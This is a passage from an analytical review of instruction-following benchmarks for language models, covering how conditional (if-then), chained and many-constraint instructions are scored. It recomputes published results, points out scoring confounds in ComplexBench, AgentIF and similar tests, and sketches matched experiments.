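The way Xu and colleagues selected tasks could hide such a loss. They kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. A task with three hard constraints is less likely to pass this filter than a task with one, so the three-constraint tasks they kept probably contain easier constraints than the one-constraint tasks.

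Multiplying the average rates underestimates success here too. Even at 40.1% per constraint, independence would give all-pass rates of 16.1% for two constraints and 6.4% for three, both well below the observed rates. Differences between models can't be the main reason for the gap this time. Among the Claude and open-weight models, success on single constraints ranged from 16.4% to 40.7%, and each model's success rate with three constraints was about a third of its rate with one. If failures were independent and the per-constraint rate constant, that fraction would be only 17% (0.407²) for the best of these models and less than 3% for the weakest. Failures must therefore cluster by task, with some tasks being easy or hard across all their constraints.

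Lengthening the conversation from four to ten turns made no detectable difference, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final response. This is only weak evidence that extra length is harmless in ComplexBench, where conditional prompts are much longer than plain lists. A model can mostly ignore the earlier turns of a chat once it has noted the constraints, but it may have to read a long document closely to find out which branch applies. Xu and colleagues also cite SEQUOR, a study of 50-turn conversations in which accuracy did fall with length.

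### ComplexBench against the baseline

The number of constraints cannot explain ComplexBench's drop on Selection. Single-layer Selection instructions average 2.06 constraints, while And instructions average 4.14, so if the count determined the score, Selection would score at least as high as And.

The answer is less clear for Chain, because its instructions average 5.9 constraints. If each extra constraint multiplied the per-constraint rate by 0.922, as in Vasileva's test, GPT-4's score would fall from 0.881 on And to 0.762 on Chain, close to the observed 0.766. But the same factor would give GPT-4 a score of 1.04 on single-layer Selection, above the maximum of 1, so it can't simply carry over to ComplexBench. If the per-constraint rate instead stays flat as constraints are added, as in ComplexIF, the extra constraints explain none of the drop on Chain.

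For Selection, the scoring rule is a better candidate. ComplexBench fails every question about a branch if the response did not take that branch, and a plain list has no question on which everything else depends. A rough calculation from the published averages, which Wen and colleagues do not make themselves, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model is exactly as good at Selection as at And, and passes every question, including the one about the branch, at its And rate a. A single-layer Selection has 2.91 questions on average. One is about the branch, and the other 1.91 count only if the model also passes that one. The expected score is then

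(a + 1.91 × a²) / 2.91.

For GPT-4, a is 0.881, and the formula gives (0.881 + 1.482) / 2.91 = 0.812.

| Model | And, observed | Single-layer Selection, expected | Single-layer Selection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.886 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 0.845 | 0.759 | 0.661 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.815 | 0.718 | 0.649 |

The rule could account for all of GPT-4's drop and about half of the drop for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. On average, it could account for 10 of the 17 points between And and single-layer Selection. The other 14 models all scored below the expected value, so Selection did seem somewhat harder for most models than the rule alone would suggest.

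These figures are rough. The 80 single-layer instructions have only about 233 questions in total, so GPT-4's score has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, and its near-perfect match is partly luck. The 14 shortfalls aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 80 instructions. If those instructions happened to be hard for reasons unrelated to their structure, all the models would fall short.

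### Where the rest of the drop arises

The calculation assumes that models pass the branch question as often as any other, but most don't. In Wen and colleagues' detailed results, GPT-4 passed 82.2% of the questions about Selection, Claude 3 Opus passed 78.5%, and GPT-3.5 passed 64.6%, which is 20 points below its pass rate for And.

The formula can use these rates instead. If b is the pass rate on branch questions and a is still the And rate, the expected score on all Selection instructions, which average 4.24 questions, is

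b × (1 + 3.24 × a) / 4.24.

| Model | Selection at all depths, expected | Selection at all depths, observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.747 | 0.765 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 0.570 | 0.561 |

The expected score is within about two points of the observed one for all 15 models. Some of this agreement is built in, because the branch questions are part of the Selection score. The rest suggests that once a response counts as having taken the right branch, models meet the constraints in that branch about as often as they meet constraints in a plain list. Nearly all of the extra loss on Selection comes from the branch question.

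This seems to count against Wen and colleagues' suspicion that models struggle to carry out the right branch without interference from the others. But the judge is instructed to answer the branch question by checking whether the response completes the branch's task, so a model that chooses the right branch and then does the task badly may still fail the question. Interference from other branches could therefore be part of the loss.

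Both calculations also assume that each instruction has one branch question and that every other question depends on it. This isn't true of one example in the data released by Wen and colleagues. The instruction describes two countries, and the model must judge whether each has special drawing rights, a reserve asset issued by the International Monetary Fund. If a country has them, the model must write an application to draw on them, in bullet points and at least 300 characters long. Otherwise it must explain why not, in at most 100 characters. The example has nine questions, including two branch questions. A model loses five marks if it misjudges the first country and four if it misjudges the second.

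It would be better to score the responses again without the rule. The paper compares scoring with and without it only on agreement with human judges, and neither the paper nor the repository's documentation reports model scores without it. The released files contain the responses of all 15 models, and each question has a "dep" field that lists the questions it depends on, so a researcher could ignore that field and recompute the scores.

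The recomputed scores might rise by less than the formula suggests, because the judge has to answer no when a response lacks the thing a question asks about. If a model misjudges the first country and writes an explanation instead of an application, it fails the question about whether the application is in bullet points, with or without the rule. The model would still lose several marks for one wrong choice because the questions overlap. For a fair comparison, the questions for a plain list would need to overlap to a similar degree.

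### Other differences between the prompts

Single-layer Selection prompts are nearly three times as long as And prompts, and the two groups may also contain different kinds of constraint. Some kinds are much harder than others. In Vasileva's test, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but correctly stated the word count of their own response only 13% of the time. If one group had just a few more of the hard kinds, the scores would differ by several points even if the structure had no effect.

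The most serious confound is probably that a model has to judge the input correctly before it can take the right branch, while a plain list may require no such judgement. The example about special drawing rights tests economics as much as following an if-then instruction. Its answer key is also questionable. It lists the second country, a wealthy IMF member, as having no such rights, but the IMF allocates them to rich and poor members alike. A model that answers on that basis would lose four marks out of nine for a defensible answer.

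ComplexBench's step-by-step experiment with GPT-3.5 comes closest to removing these differences, because it kept the same scoring questions but took away the structure. Scores fell, when they should have risen if structure were the main difficulty. However, the switch to a conversation may have caused the fall.

### A matched comparison

A cleaner experiment would hold the applicable constraints fixed and change one thing at a time. For the review of the late lamp, four constraints apply: a summary of one sentence, at most 20 words long, and a reply that begins with "We are sorry" and is signed "Delivery Team". Four versions of the prompt could ask for exactly this:

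| Version | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Plain | The review and the four constraints, with no conditions |
| Padded | The same, plus unrelated text that makes it as long as the full instruction |
| Condition given | The full if-then instruction, plus a note that the review is negative and about delivery |
| Condition inferred | The full if-then instruction, with no note |

All four versions would keep the two tasks in the same order, so that only the conditional part varies. Every response would get the same four checks, with no dependency rule. The all-pass rate on the plain version would then give the stacking baseline directly, with no need to assume that failures are independent.

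Length would explain a drop from "plain" to "padded". The if-then form, including the distraction of branches that don't apply, would explain a drop from "padded" to "condition given". Having to judge the review would explain a drop from "condition given" to "condition inferred".

A researcher could separate the effect of the logic from the effect of the distraction with a fifth version that lists the other branches' rules but says they belong to an old policy. The separation would be incomplete, because "ignore these rules" is itself a simple condition.

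As in ComplexBench, the tester would need to vary the input so that each branch applies equally often. Varying the order of the branches would reveal whether a model tends to follow whichever comes first.

The experiment would need more prompts than ComplexBench has. Suppose a difference of five points matters, and two versions of a prompt lead to different verdicts one time in five. Detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 625 prompts in each version. ComplexBench has 80 single-layer Selections, many of which share their branches. A generator like Vasileva's could produce enough prompts, since it already combines constraints that programs can check. She tested only plain lists and left conditional and nested instructions to future work.

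## What goes wrong when steps must be done in order?

A later task in a Chain may use an earlier task's output, so a Chain can fail in ways that a plain list cannot. ComplexBench's lower scores on Chain do not show whether the failures were of this kind or which ones occurred.

### Three kinds of failure

The running example asks for a summary of the lamp review in at most 20 words, then a reply based on the summary. A model may skip a step or change the order. For example, it may write the reply straight from the review and add the summary afterwards, or leave the summary out. A grader can see these mistakes in the response. But if the model writes the summary first and then ignores it, the grader probably can't tell, because a good reply looks much the same whether or not it uses the summary.

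An early error may also carry into later steps. Suppose the summary is "The customer is unhappy with the lamp." It is one sentence and short enough, so it passes both checks, but it leaves out the late delivery. A model that relied on it would sign the reply "Support Team", which is right for a faulty lamp but not for a late delivery. The checks would record a failure in the reply, although the mistake was in the summary.

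Finally, a model may do a later step well but break an earlier constraint by doing it. This is unlikely in the running example, since the reply doesn't alter the summary. But suppose the third task were "Finally, add the order number and delivery date to the summary." If the model adds both and the summary grows from 17 words to 23, a checker that tested only the first version would miss the problem. None of the benchmarks discussed below measures this kind of failure separately.

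Researchers disagree about how to mark a step that builds on an earlier error. ComplexBench fails everything that depends on a missing earlier task. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and where possible gives it the same error type as the original mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) count a step as correct if it follows from the previous result, even a wrong one, so the "Support Team" signature would pass under their rule.

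### Two tests from 2024

*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) has 800 prompts with two to six instructions each, and each instruction is meant to depend on the one before. The tasks are editing a text word by word, answering questions about a passage and then revising it, solving math problems in stages, and carrying out commands on a system protected by passwords or permissions. GPT-4 got the last step right in 91.5% of the math prompts and 77% of the security prompts, but 42.5% of the editing prompts and 37.5% of the question-answering ones. All four tasks average between four and five steps, so the kind of step mattered far more than the number of steps.

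Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from step to step for all 11 models. They expected this because errors carry over. They also found models mixing up instructions. For example, Llama-3-70B was told to delete the word "the" and also deleted "film", a word from the next instruction.

The benchmark's own results show that a correct last step does not prove that all the earlier steps were correct, although the benchmark assumes it does. Llama-3-70B passed the last step in 18% of the editing prompts, each of which has at least three steps. If it had done every step correctly in those prompts, it would have averaged at least 0.54 steps before its first error across all the editing prompts (0.18 × 3). The reported average is 0.40, so some responses must have passed the last check despite an earlier mistake.

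In *Chain-of-Instructions*, Hayati, Jung and colleagues (2024) define a chain more strictly, requiring the output of each instruction to be the input of the next. "Generate a blog-like title in French", for example, becomes three steps: write a title, make it sound like a blog post, and translate it. They trained two small models on such chains and scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers. On three-step chains, the trained Mistral-7B scored 81 on the first step, 69 on the second and 33 on the third.

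The steps differ in kind, so this apparent steep decline is hard to attribute to their order alone. Classification tasks, for instance, could only come last. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference answers for the later steps, and when Hayati and colleagues inspected samples of 100 chains, they judged only 75% of the two-step chains and 59% of the three-step chains valid. The second step scored 69 in three-step chains and only 49 in two-step chains, so a step's position doesn't determine its score.

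### Instructions made from computer code

*LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes constraints on style and format, so that a model only has to carry out the logic. It uses solutions to programming-contest problems, chosen because they simulate a process step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini replaced the meaningful names in the code with generic ones, so that a model under test couldn't guess the purpose. It also made the functions more complicated and added state trackers, which are variables that record, for example, how often a loop runs. Then it described each function in conversational English and checked the description against the code.

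The resulting benchmark has 426 instructions, averaging 662 words each, and 3,050 test inputs. The instructions contain 2,049 loops and 2,253 conditions in total, along with nested structures and recursion (a procedure that calls itself). Five computer scientists, all co-authors, compared the descriptions with the code line by line and judged 97% of them complete and correct.

The model under test sees only the English description and an input, and it may not write code or use tools. Its answer must match the result of running the code, including every state tracker. To pass an instruction, it must match on all of that instruction's roughly seven test inputs.

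One of the instructions shows why the trackers are useful. The model sorts a list from largest to smallest, takes the numbers one at a time, adds each to a running total and drops it into a "bag". If the bag is now fuller than ever before, the model records its size. Then, if the total is below zero, it removes the smallest number from the bag and subtracts it from the total. For the list 5, −3, −4, the steps are:

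| Number taken | Total | Bag | Largest size so far | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | none |
| −3 | 2 | 5, −3 | 2 | none |
| −4 | −2 | 5, −3, −4 | 3 | −4, so the total returns to 2 |

The output is the number of items left in the bag, which is 2. The trackers should show one removal and a largest size of 3. A model that removed the −4 before recording the size would also output 2, but the tracker would reveal the wrong order by showing a largest size of 2 instead of 3.

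### Results by model and difficulty

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, counting a model with and without thinking (written reasoning before the response) as two. Fifteen of the 21 passed fewer than 60% of the instructions. The table shows the share passed, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 74.1 | 85.0 |
| o3 | 89.4 | 84.8 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
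| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 81.7 | 75.9 | 51.1 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 69.0 | 37.9 | 24.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 50.0 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.7 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 19.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

The other three models above 60% also came from OpenAI: GPT-5-mini (80.8%), o4-mini (76.3%) and o3-mini (71.1%). Since o4-mini wrote the instructions, its score may be slightly inflated. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced the top scorers.

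Strict marking accounts for much of the low scores, as in ComplexBench's coherent test. GPT-4o passed only 20.7% of the instructions, but it could have handled up to about 80% of single inputs correctly.

The difficulty levels come from a formula applied to the code:

score = 3D + 2F + C + 0.5L,

where D is the depth of nesting, F the number of function calls, C the number of decision points (such as ifs and loops) and L the number of lines. A hard instruction therefore tends to be longer, more deeply nested and more laborious all at once. The drop from easy to hard is real, but it can't be assigned to any one of these, and there is no plain version of the same work to serve as a stacking baseline.

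Models got the output right more often than the trackers. On hard instructions, GPT-4.1-mini's outputs were correct for 71.2% and its trackers for 49.6%. Zhang and colleagues infer that models sometimes reach the answer without following the prescribed steps. In one of their examples, a model skipped a function call whose result made no difference, so it counted 12 calls instead of 13 and still gave the right output. But a model that performs every step and loses count also gets the output right and the tracker wrong, so the gap overstates how often models take shortcuts.

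### Which errors occur, and why thinking helps

GPT-4.1 sorted the failures into five types:

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Control flow | wrong number of passes through a loop, or wrong branch |
| State tracking | losing or failing to update a value |
| Misinterpretation | misreading what a step requires |
| Missing elements | leaving out a loop, branch or special case |
| Wrong order | using a value before setting it |

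The most common errors were in control flow, state tracking and interpretation. Control-flow errors made up 53.5% of failures by Google's Gemma-3-27B, and state-tracking errors 38.8% of those by Claude Sonnet 4. Missing elements and wrong order each mostly accounted for less than 10%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models usually identify what to do and roughly when, but make mistakes carrying it out.

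These categories probably undercount skipped steps, because a model that stops a loop too early also skips a step. In one example labelled "wrong order", a model left a loop one pass early and combined seven numbers instead of eight. The researchers could equally have labelled this a control-flow error or a missing step, and they acknowledge that the types overlap. The labels also don't record which step went wrong first, so they can't show how much of a failure carried over from an earlier step.

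Thinking improved every model that Zhang and colleagues tested both with and without it. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 26 points, Qwen3-32B 22, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19 and Qwen3-8B 15. Claude Sonnet 4's gain was 13 points on easy instructions, 38 on medium and 27 on hard. In the cases they examined, the model had either solved the problem while thinking or drawn up a detailed plan.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 27,324 instructions of the same kind, rewarding it only when both the output and the trackers were right. It gained 16.7 points on a smaller version of the benchmark and 31.4 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. This suggests the test measures a fairly general skill in step-by-step reasoning.

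The design tests well whether a model can carry out a procedure, since the code supplies an exact answer and no judge has to interpret the response. Zhang and colleagues filtered out very large numbers and loops so that failures would reflect instruction following alone, but some instructions still require the model to convert numbers to binary and compare them bit by bit, where a slip is a calculation error. The design also doesn't test whether a model keeps to a word limit or a tone while it works through the steps, or whether a later step violates either one.

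### Many tasks with many constraints

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restore those constraints in *EIFBENCH*. Each of their 1,000 prompts, mostly in Chinese, contains 6 to 12 tasks and an average of 74 constraints, and GPT-4o judges the responses. On prompts about two-person dialogues, DeepSeek-R1 did best, meeting 79% of constraints and getting 35% of tasks fully correct. Only two of its 450 responses met every constraint in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had two such responses, GPT-4o had one, and the other 15 models had none.

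With so many constraints, such low all-pass rates are weak evidence about the effect of order. Some tasks depend on one another and others run in parallel, but Zou and colleagues don't score the two kinds separately or break scores down by position. They also acknowledge that the links between tasks could be stronger.

Qwen3-32B more than tripled its score on LogicIF with thinking, but gained almost nothing on EIFBench. On plain texts, it got 20.5% of tasks fully correct with thinking and 20.7% without. On dialogues, thinking raised that share by only one or two points. Thinking seems to help much more with working through a procedure than with meeting a long list of constraints, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

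### Do later steps fail more often than their position predicts?

If a model never recovers from an error, the pᵏ formula for plain lists also applies to k steps in order, where p is the chance of getting each step right. Accuracy would then fall from step to step even if later steps were no harder. The test of whether they are harder is whether the chance of a new error rises.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of how it might. Let q_t be the chance of failure at step t, and q_t^clean the chance if all the earlier steps were correct. Then

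q_t ≈ q_t^clean + c × (q₁ + … + q_(t−1)),

where c is the effect of earlier errors. If all steps are equally hard, with a clean failure rate q, this becomes q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q at 2% and c at 0.1, the chance of failure would rise to 4.7% by the tenth step. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data in that paper. It also shows why the question is hard to settle, since a rising failure rate could equally mean that the later steps are harder.

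SIFo's published averages allow a rough check. The table takes the constant p that would produce GPT-4's success rate on the last step, given the benchmark's mix of lengths, and calculates how many steps GPT-4 should complete before its first error:

| Task | Last step correct | Steps before first error, expected | Steps before first error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 91.5% | 3.79 | 3.74 |
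| Security rules | 77.0% | 3.45 | 3.57 |
| Text editing | 42.5% | 2.37 | 1.83 |

If later steps were harder, the first error would come late and the observed number would be higher than expected. Only the security task shows this pattern, and only slightly. In text editing, either the first error comes early or the check on the last step is too lenient, as it was for Llama-3-70B. Question answering alternates between two kinds of step, so a constant p makes little sense there. Accumulating errors are therefore enough to explain most of the decline for GPT-4.

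In a test of longer procedures, accuracy fell much more slowly than the formula predicts. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models explicit lists of simple arithmetic steps in a single prompt. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95, whereas a constant p that gives 63% at 5 steps would give about 0.02% at 95. These averages pool strong and weak models, as Vasileva's do, and also pool easy additions with multiplications that produce enormous numbers, so the slower decline doesn't mean that later steps are easier.

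In the same study, the share of responses that contained a readable answer fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps, so missing answers could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure required, although a model can do a step without writing it down. Accuracy fell by a further 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one, so retrieving an old result seems to be difficult in itself.

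How far an early error spreads depends on the set-up. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted wrong numbers into Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to math problems. An error in the second step lowered accuracy by 15%, and one in the last of four steps lowered it by 52%. The model evidently recovered from many early errors, but it had little chance to recover from one in the last step. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis, Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when it received all the steps in one prompt. It completed none when each step had its own prompt and script, because a wrong file path stopped every run at the second step. This result may be relevant to the drop in GPT-3.5's scores when Wen and colleagues split ComplexBench's instructions into turns.

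A better test would compare the same step on its own and in a chain, but benchmarks rarely do so. *HospitalBench* (2026), a test of simulated hospital robots, criticizes the earlier robot benchmarks it reviews for this omission. Sinha and colleagues came close to this comparison by controlling the earlier steps. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and the models had to keep a running total as new words arrived, one per turn. Even when the scoring did not count an earlier wrong total against later answers, accuracy declined over the turns.

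To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in this history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Among the models run without thinking, the largest were nearly perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them worse. Later steps can therefore fail more often than a constant error rate predicts, partly because of the model's own earlier mistakes.

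Thinking removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, which stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation and they did not refer back to their earlier totals when working on a new turn.

That experiment used a conversation, whereas a Chain usually arrives in one prompt. When Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a constant error rate, GPT-5 would make about one mistake per 10,000 steps. However, the order of the numbers doesn't change their sum, so the task tests whether a model can complete many steps correctly more than whether it keeps them in order.

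## Do if-then instructions fail in ways of their own?

Unlike a plain list or a Chain, a Selection contains text that the model should not act on. In ComplexBench, most of the extra loss on Selection comes from the question of whether the response took the right branch. A response can fail that question for several reasons.

### Five operations and their errors

To follow an if-then instruction, a model has to detect the condition, determine whether it holds, pick the matching branch, and carry it out without carrying out the others. Each of these steps can fail separately. In the running example, the correct reply about the late lamp opens with "We are sorry" and ends with "Delivery Team".

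| Operation | Typical error | Example in the reply about the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the condition | Treats a conditional rule as if it always applied | Opens with "Thank you", the first opening in the prompt |
| Judge whether it holds | Misreads the review | Takes the soaked box for a product fault and ends with "Support Team" |
| Pick the branch | Judges correctly but follows the wrong rule | Apologises for the late delivery and ends with "Support Team" |
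| Carry out the branch | Misses a constraint in the right branch | Ends with "The Delivery Department" |
| Leave the other branches alone | Mixes in a rule that should stay dormant | Ends with "Delivery Team and Support Team" |

A plain list requires only the fourth operation. All its constraints apply, so a model can't pick the wrong branch or follow a constraint whose condition isn't met. It may still misread the review, but that does no harm if no constraint depends on the review's content.

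A grader often can't tell these errors apart, because a reply that ends with "Support Team" may not show how the model read the review.

Applying a rule when its condition isn't met is an error only if the instruction meant the rule to apply in no other case. In the running example, the 40-word limit belongs to the positive branch, but a 30-word reply to an unhappy customer breaks no rule. Refunding postage on an order that arrived on time would be an error, because a shop that offers the refund for late deliveries doesn't want to give it for everything else.

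### Checkers that get the condition wrong

Suppose the shop adds the rule "If the complaint is about delivery, and only then, refund the postage." There are four possible outcomes, and three kinds of checker treat them differently:

| Complaint | Reply | Checker that ignores the condition | Checker that skips dormant rules | Checker that tests both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Offers the refund | pass | pass | pass |
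| Late delivery | Offers no refund | fail | fail | fail |
| Flickering bulb | Offers the refund | pass | not scored | fail |
| Flickering bulb | Offers no refund | fail | not scored | pass |

The checker that ignores the condition gets both bulb cases backwards. The checker that skips rules whose conditions aren't met makes no wrong judgements, but it can't detect a refund the customer shouldn't have received. A model that refunds everybody would score 100% with either checker.

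This blind spot matters less when an instruction has an explicit "otherwise" branch, as most of the running example does. One of the rules always applies, and a model that follows the wrong one usually fails to follow the right one. The blind spot matters most for rules with no "otherwise", where the model should do nothing if the condition is false.

### Scores for conditional constraints in AgentIF

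*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scored conditional constraints separately from others. The benchmark covers agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks, often with tools such as a search engine. The researchers took the standing instructions of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industrial use. GPT-4o generated about 20 user requests for each, automatic filters removed redundant ones, and people rewrote the rest. This produced 707 instructions, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

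GPT-4o also extracted the constraints, and people checked them. Each constraint is either plain (stated outright), conditional, or implied by an example in the prompt. A condition can concern the input or the model's output. For example, a formatting rule might apply only if the response uses Markdown. Constraints are also classified separately by whether they concern format, meaning or tool use. Code checks the simplest constraints, GPT-4o judges those that need interpretation, and the rest are checked using both.

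All 15 models did worse on conditional constraints than on plain ones, by between 13 and 24 points. The average gap was 19 points. The table shows the percentage of constraints met by six of the models:

| Model | Plain | Conditional | Implied by example | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 80.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 | 43.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5 | 35.6 | 82.7 | 43.2 |
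| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 87.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 84.5 | 40.8 |
| Crab-DPO-7B | 48.3 | 24.3 | 57.5 | 41.9 |

These are per-constraint rates, so the gap doesn't come from conditional prompts having more chances to fail. Both kinds of constraint also appear in the same long prompts, which removes much of the difference in length that confounds the comparison in ComplexBench.

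But the conditional constraints may also require harder things. Models met only about 43% of the constraints on tool use, so if conditional constraints often concern tools, part of the gap comes from tool use rather than from the condition. The 707 instructions also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each agent's standing instructions, including their conditions, recur in about 14 of them.

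For each conditional constraint, AgentIF first checks whether the condition holds, and drops the constraint from scoring if it doesn't. It therefore can't detect when a model applies a rule whose condition is false. If the check wrongly finds that the condition holds, AgentIF will also penalize a model that was right not to apply the rule.

Such mistakes could matter a great deal if most conditions are dormant. For example, a model might face 100 active conditions and 300 dormant ones, meet 55% of the active constraints, and correctly ignore all the dormant ones. If the judge mistakes 10% of the dormant conditions for active ones, it scores 130 constraints and passes 55 of them, so the model's score falls from 55% to 42%.

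### Misjudging the condition or failing the branch

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the condition itself caused the failures. They took the conditional constraints that o1-mini, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had failed and removed the "if" part, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, "If the user asks about prices, answer in a table" would become "Answer in a table". They attributed the original failure to the condition if the model now met the constraint, and to an inability to follow the constraint if it failed again.

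More than 30% of the failures disappeared. The researchers don't compare this share with the gap in the main results, but the two are consistent. GPT-4o failed 64.9% of its conditional constraints. If it had met 30% of those, its score would have risen from 35.1% to 54.6%, close to its 58.0% on plain constraints. The same calculation puts the other three models between 54.9% and 59.0%, each within four points of its score on plain constraints. Errors about the condition could therefore account for most of the gap, even though most of the failures have another cause.

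However, the experiment probably overstates these errors. It retested only failures, and any change to a prompt will turn some failures into passes and some passes into failures. If merely rewording the prompt turned one failure in ten into a pass, a third of the 30% would have nothing to do with conditions. Retesting the constraints the models passed, and rewording some of the plain constraints they failed, would have measured this effect.

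Judge errors also inflate the share of failures attributed to misjudged conditions. In the invented example above, the model fails 75 of the 130 scored constraints, and 30 of those failures come from judge errors. With the "if" removed, the model would meet 55% of those 30, or about 16. The experiment would then attribute about a fifth of the 75 failures to misjudged conditions, although the model misjudged none.

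The label "incorrect condition checking" is also too specific. Removing the "if" makes noticing, judging and picking all unnecessary, so the experiment can't show which of them went wrong.

### When the condition is false

In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested if-then rules on answers that the rules should leave unchanged. They took multiple-choice questions from five existing tests and told models to modify the correct answer before printing it. One rule was to add one to the answer if it is a number, and otherwise to print it as it is. Some of the math questions have "none of these" as the correct answer, which a model should print unchanged. Two similar rules were to write a number in words and to write it in a particular decimal format.

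A program compares the output with the expected text, so no model acts as judge. The models could reason before answering. Across models of all sizes, rules that should have had no effect lowered accuracy by 5–20% compared with when the models only had to print the correct answer.

The largest drops, 55–75% for most models and 35% for the strongest, came from instructions to reverse the answer or change its case. We can learn little about conditions from these drops, because the instructions contain no "if" and some do change the answer (12 reversed is 21). For the remaining rules, including the three above, the drop was 5–10% for Llama models, 20–30% for Phi and Qwen models, and 10–15% for the strongest group, which included GPT-4o.

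So a dormant rule can do harm, at least in models from 2024. But the harm may not come from models applying the rule. A model that tries to write "none of these" in words will still print "none of these", which is correct. A wrong output must therefore come from something else, such as a wrong answer to the question, a letter in place of the answer's text, or an added explanation. For rules like this one, the experiment shows that an irrelevant instruction distracts models, not that they apply it.

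A test for over-firing needs an action that a model could take whether or not the condition holds, and that is visible in the output. An instruction might say "If the review mentions a safety risk, and only then, begin with URGENT." The tester would run it on reviews with and without a safety risk, and record how often the model writes URGENT for each group. A model that writes it for 90% of the risky reviews and 5% of the others separates the two groups well, with a difference of 85 percentage points. A model that writes it every time has a perfect score on the risky reviews but a difference of zero.

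Surge AI's refund example would suit such a test, because a low balance triggers a refund unless the fraud score is high. Of the four combinations of balance and fraud score, only a low balance with a low fraud score leads to a refund. The most revealing case is a low balance with a high fraud score, because the first condition holds but no refund should be given.

### Two benchmarks without a score for conditions

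Surge AI's benchmark, ComplexConstraints, contains if-then rules but doesn't score them separately. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes its 75 prompts, which professionals wrote about ordinary work such as scheduling and purchasing. One is a request for a week's staff rota at a restaurant, with extra waiting staff when new employees are in training. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, 1,559 in total, and a language model decides whether a response meets each one.

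In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest all-pass rate, 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Two of the 18 models scored 0%. The prompts include conditional constraints, but the criteria are labeled only as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. Mehta and colleagues give no scores by kind of constraint.

The overall scores can't show whether conditional criteria are harder than others. A prompt has about 21 criteria on average, and if failures were independent, a model that met 96% of them would pass about 40% of the prompts. A score like Gemini's is therefore possible even if conditional criteria are no harder. The prompts and criteria are public, so other researchers could label the conditional ones and score them separately, preferably noting whether each condition holds.

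*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on branching. Of its 174 samples, 70 are workflows in which a model must use tools in the right order and take different paths depending on what it finds. Most simulate business tasks, such as booking a flight or helping a customer with a printer, and 15 are abstract tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. Scripts check the results. Of the other samples, 64 combine content and format requirements and 40 come from medical records of user requests, and these are judged by a combination of models and rules.

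Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 70.0% of the workflow tasks, GPT-4.1 52.9% and o3-mini 51.4%. Qwen3-32B rose from 15.7% to 38.6% when it could reason before acting. Unlike AgentIF's scoring, the scripts for the business tasks compare the final state of the system with the intended one, so they should catch an unwanted booking or cancellation even if no criterion mentions it.

But a task counts as failed whether the model took the wrong branch, skipped a step or gave a tool the wrong date. Gemini got 84.4% of individual steps right, which suggests that many failed tasks contain only a few mistakes. Xue and colleagues compare tasks by length, nesting and unstated steps, but not by whether they branch. CCR-Bench shows that models struggle with workflows that contain conditions, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the conditions.

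### Judging and picking inside a model

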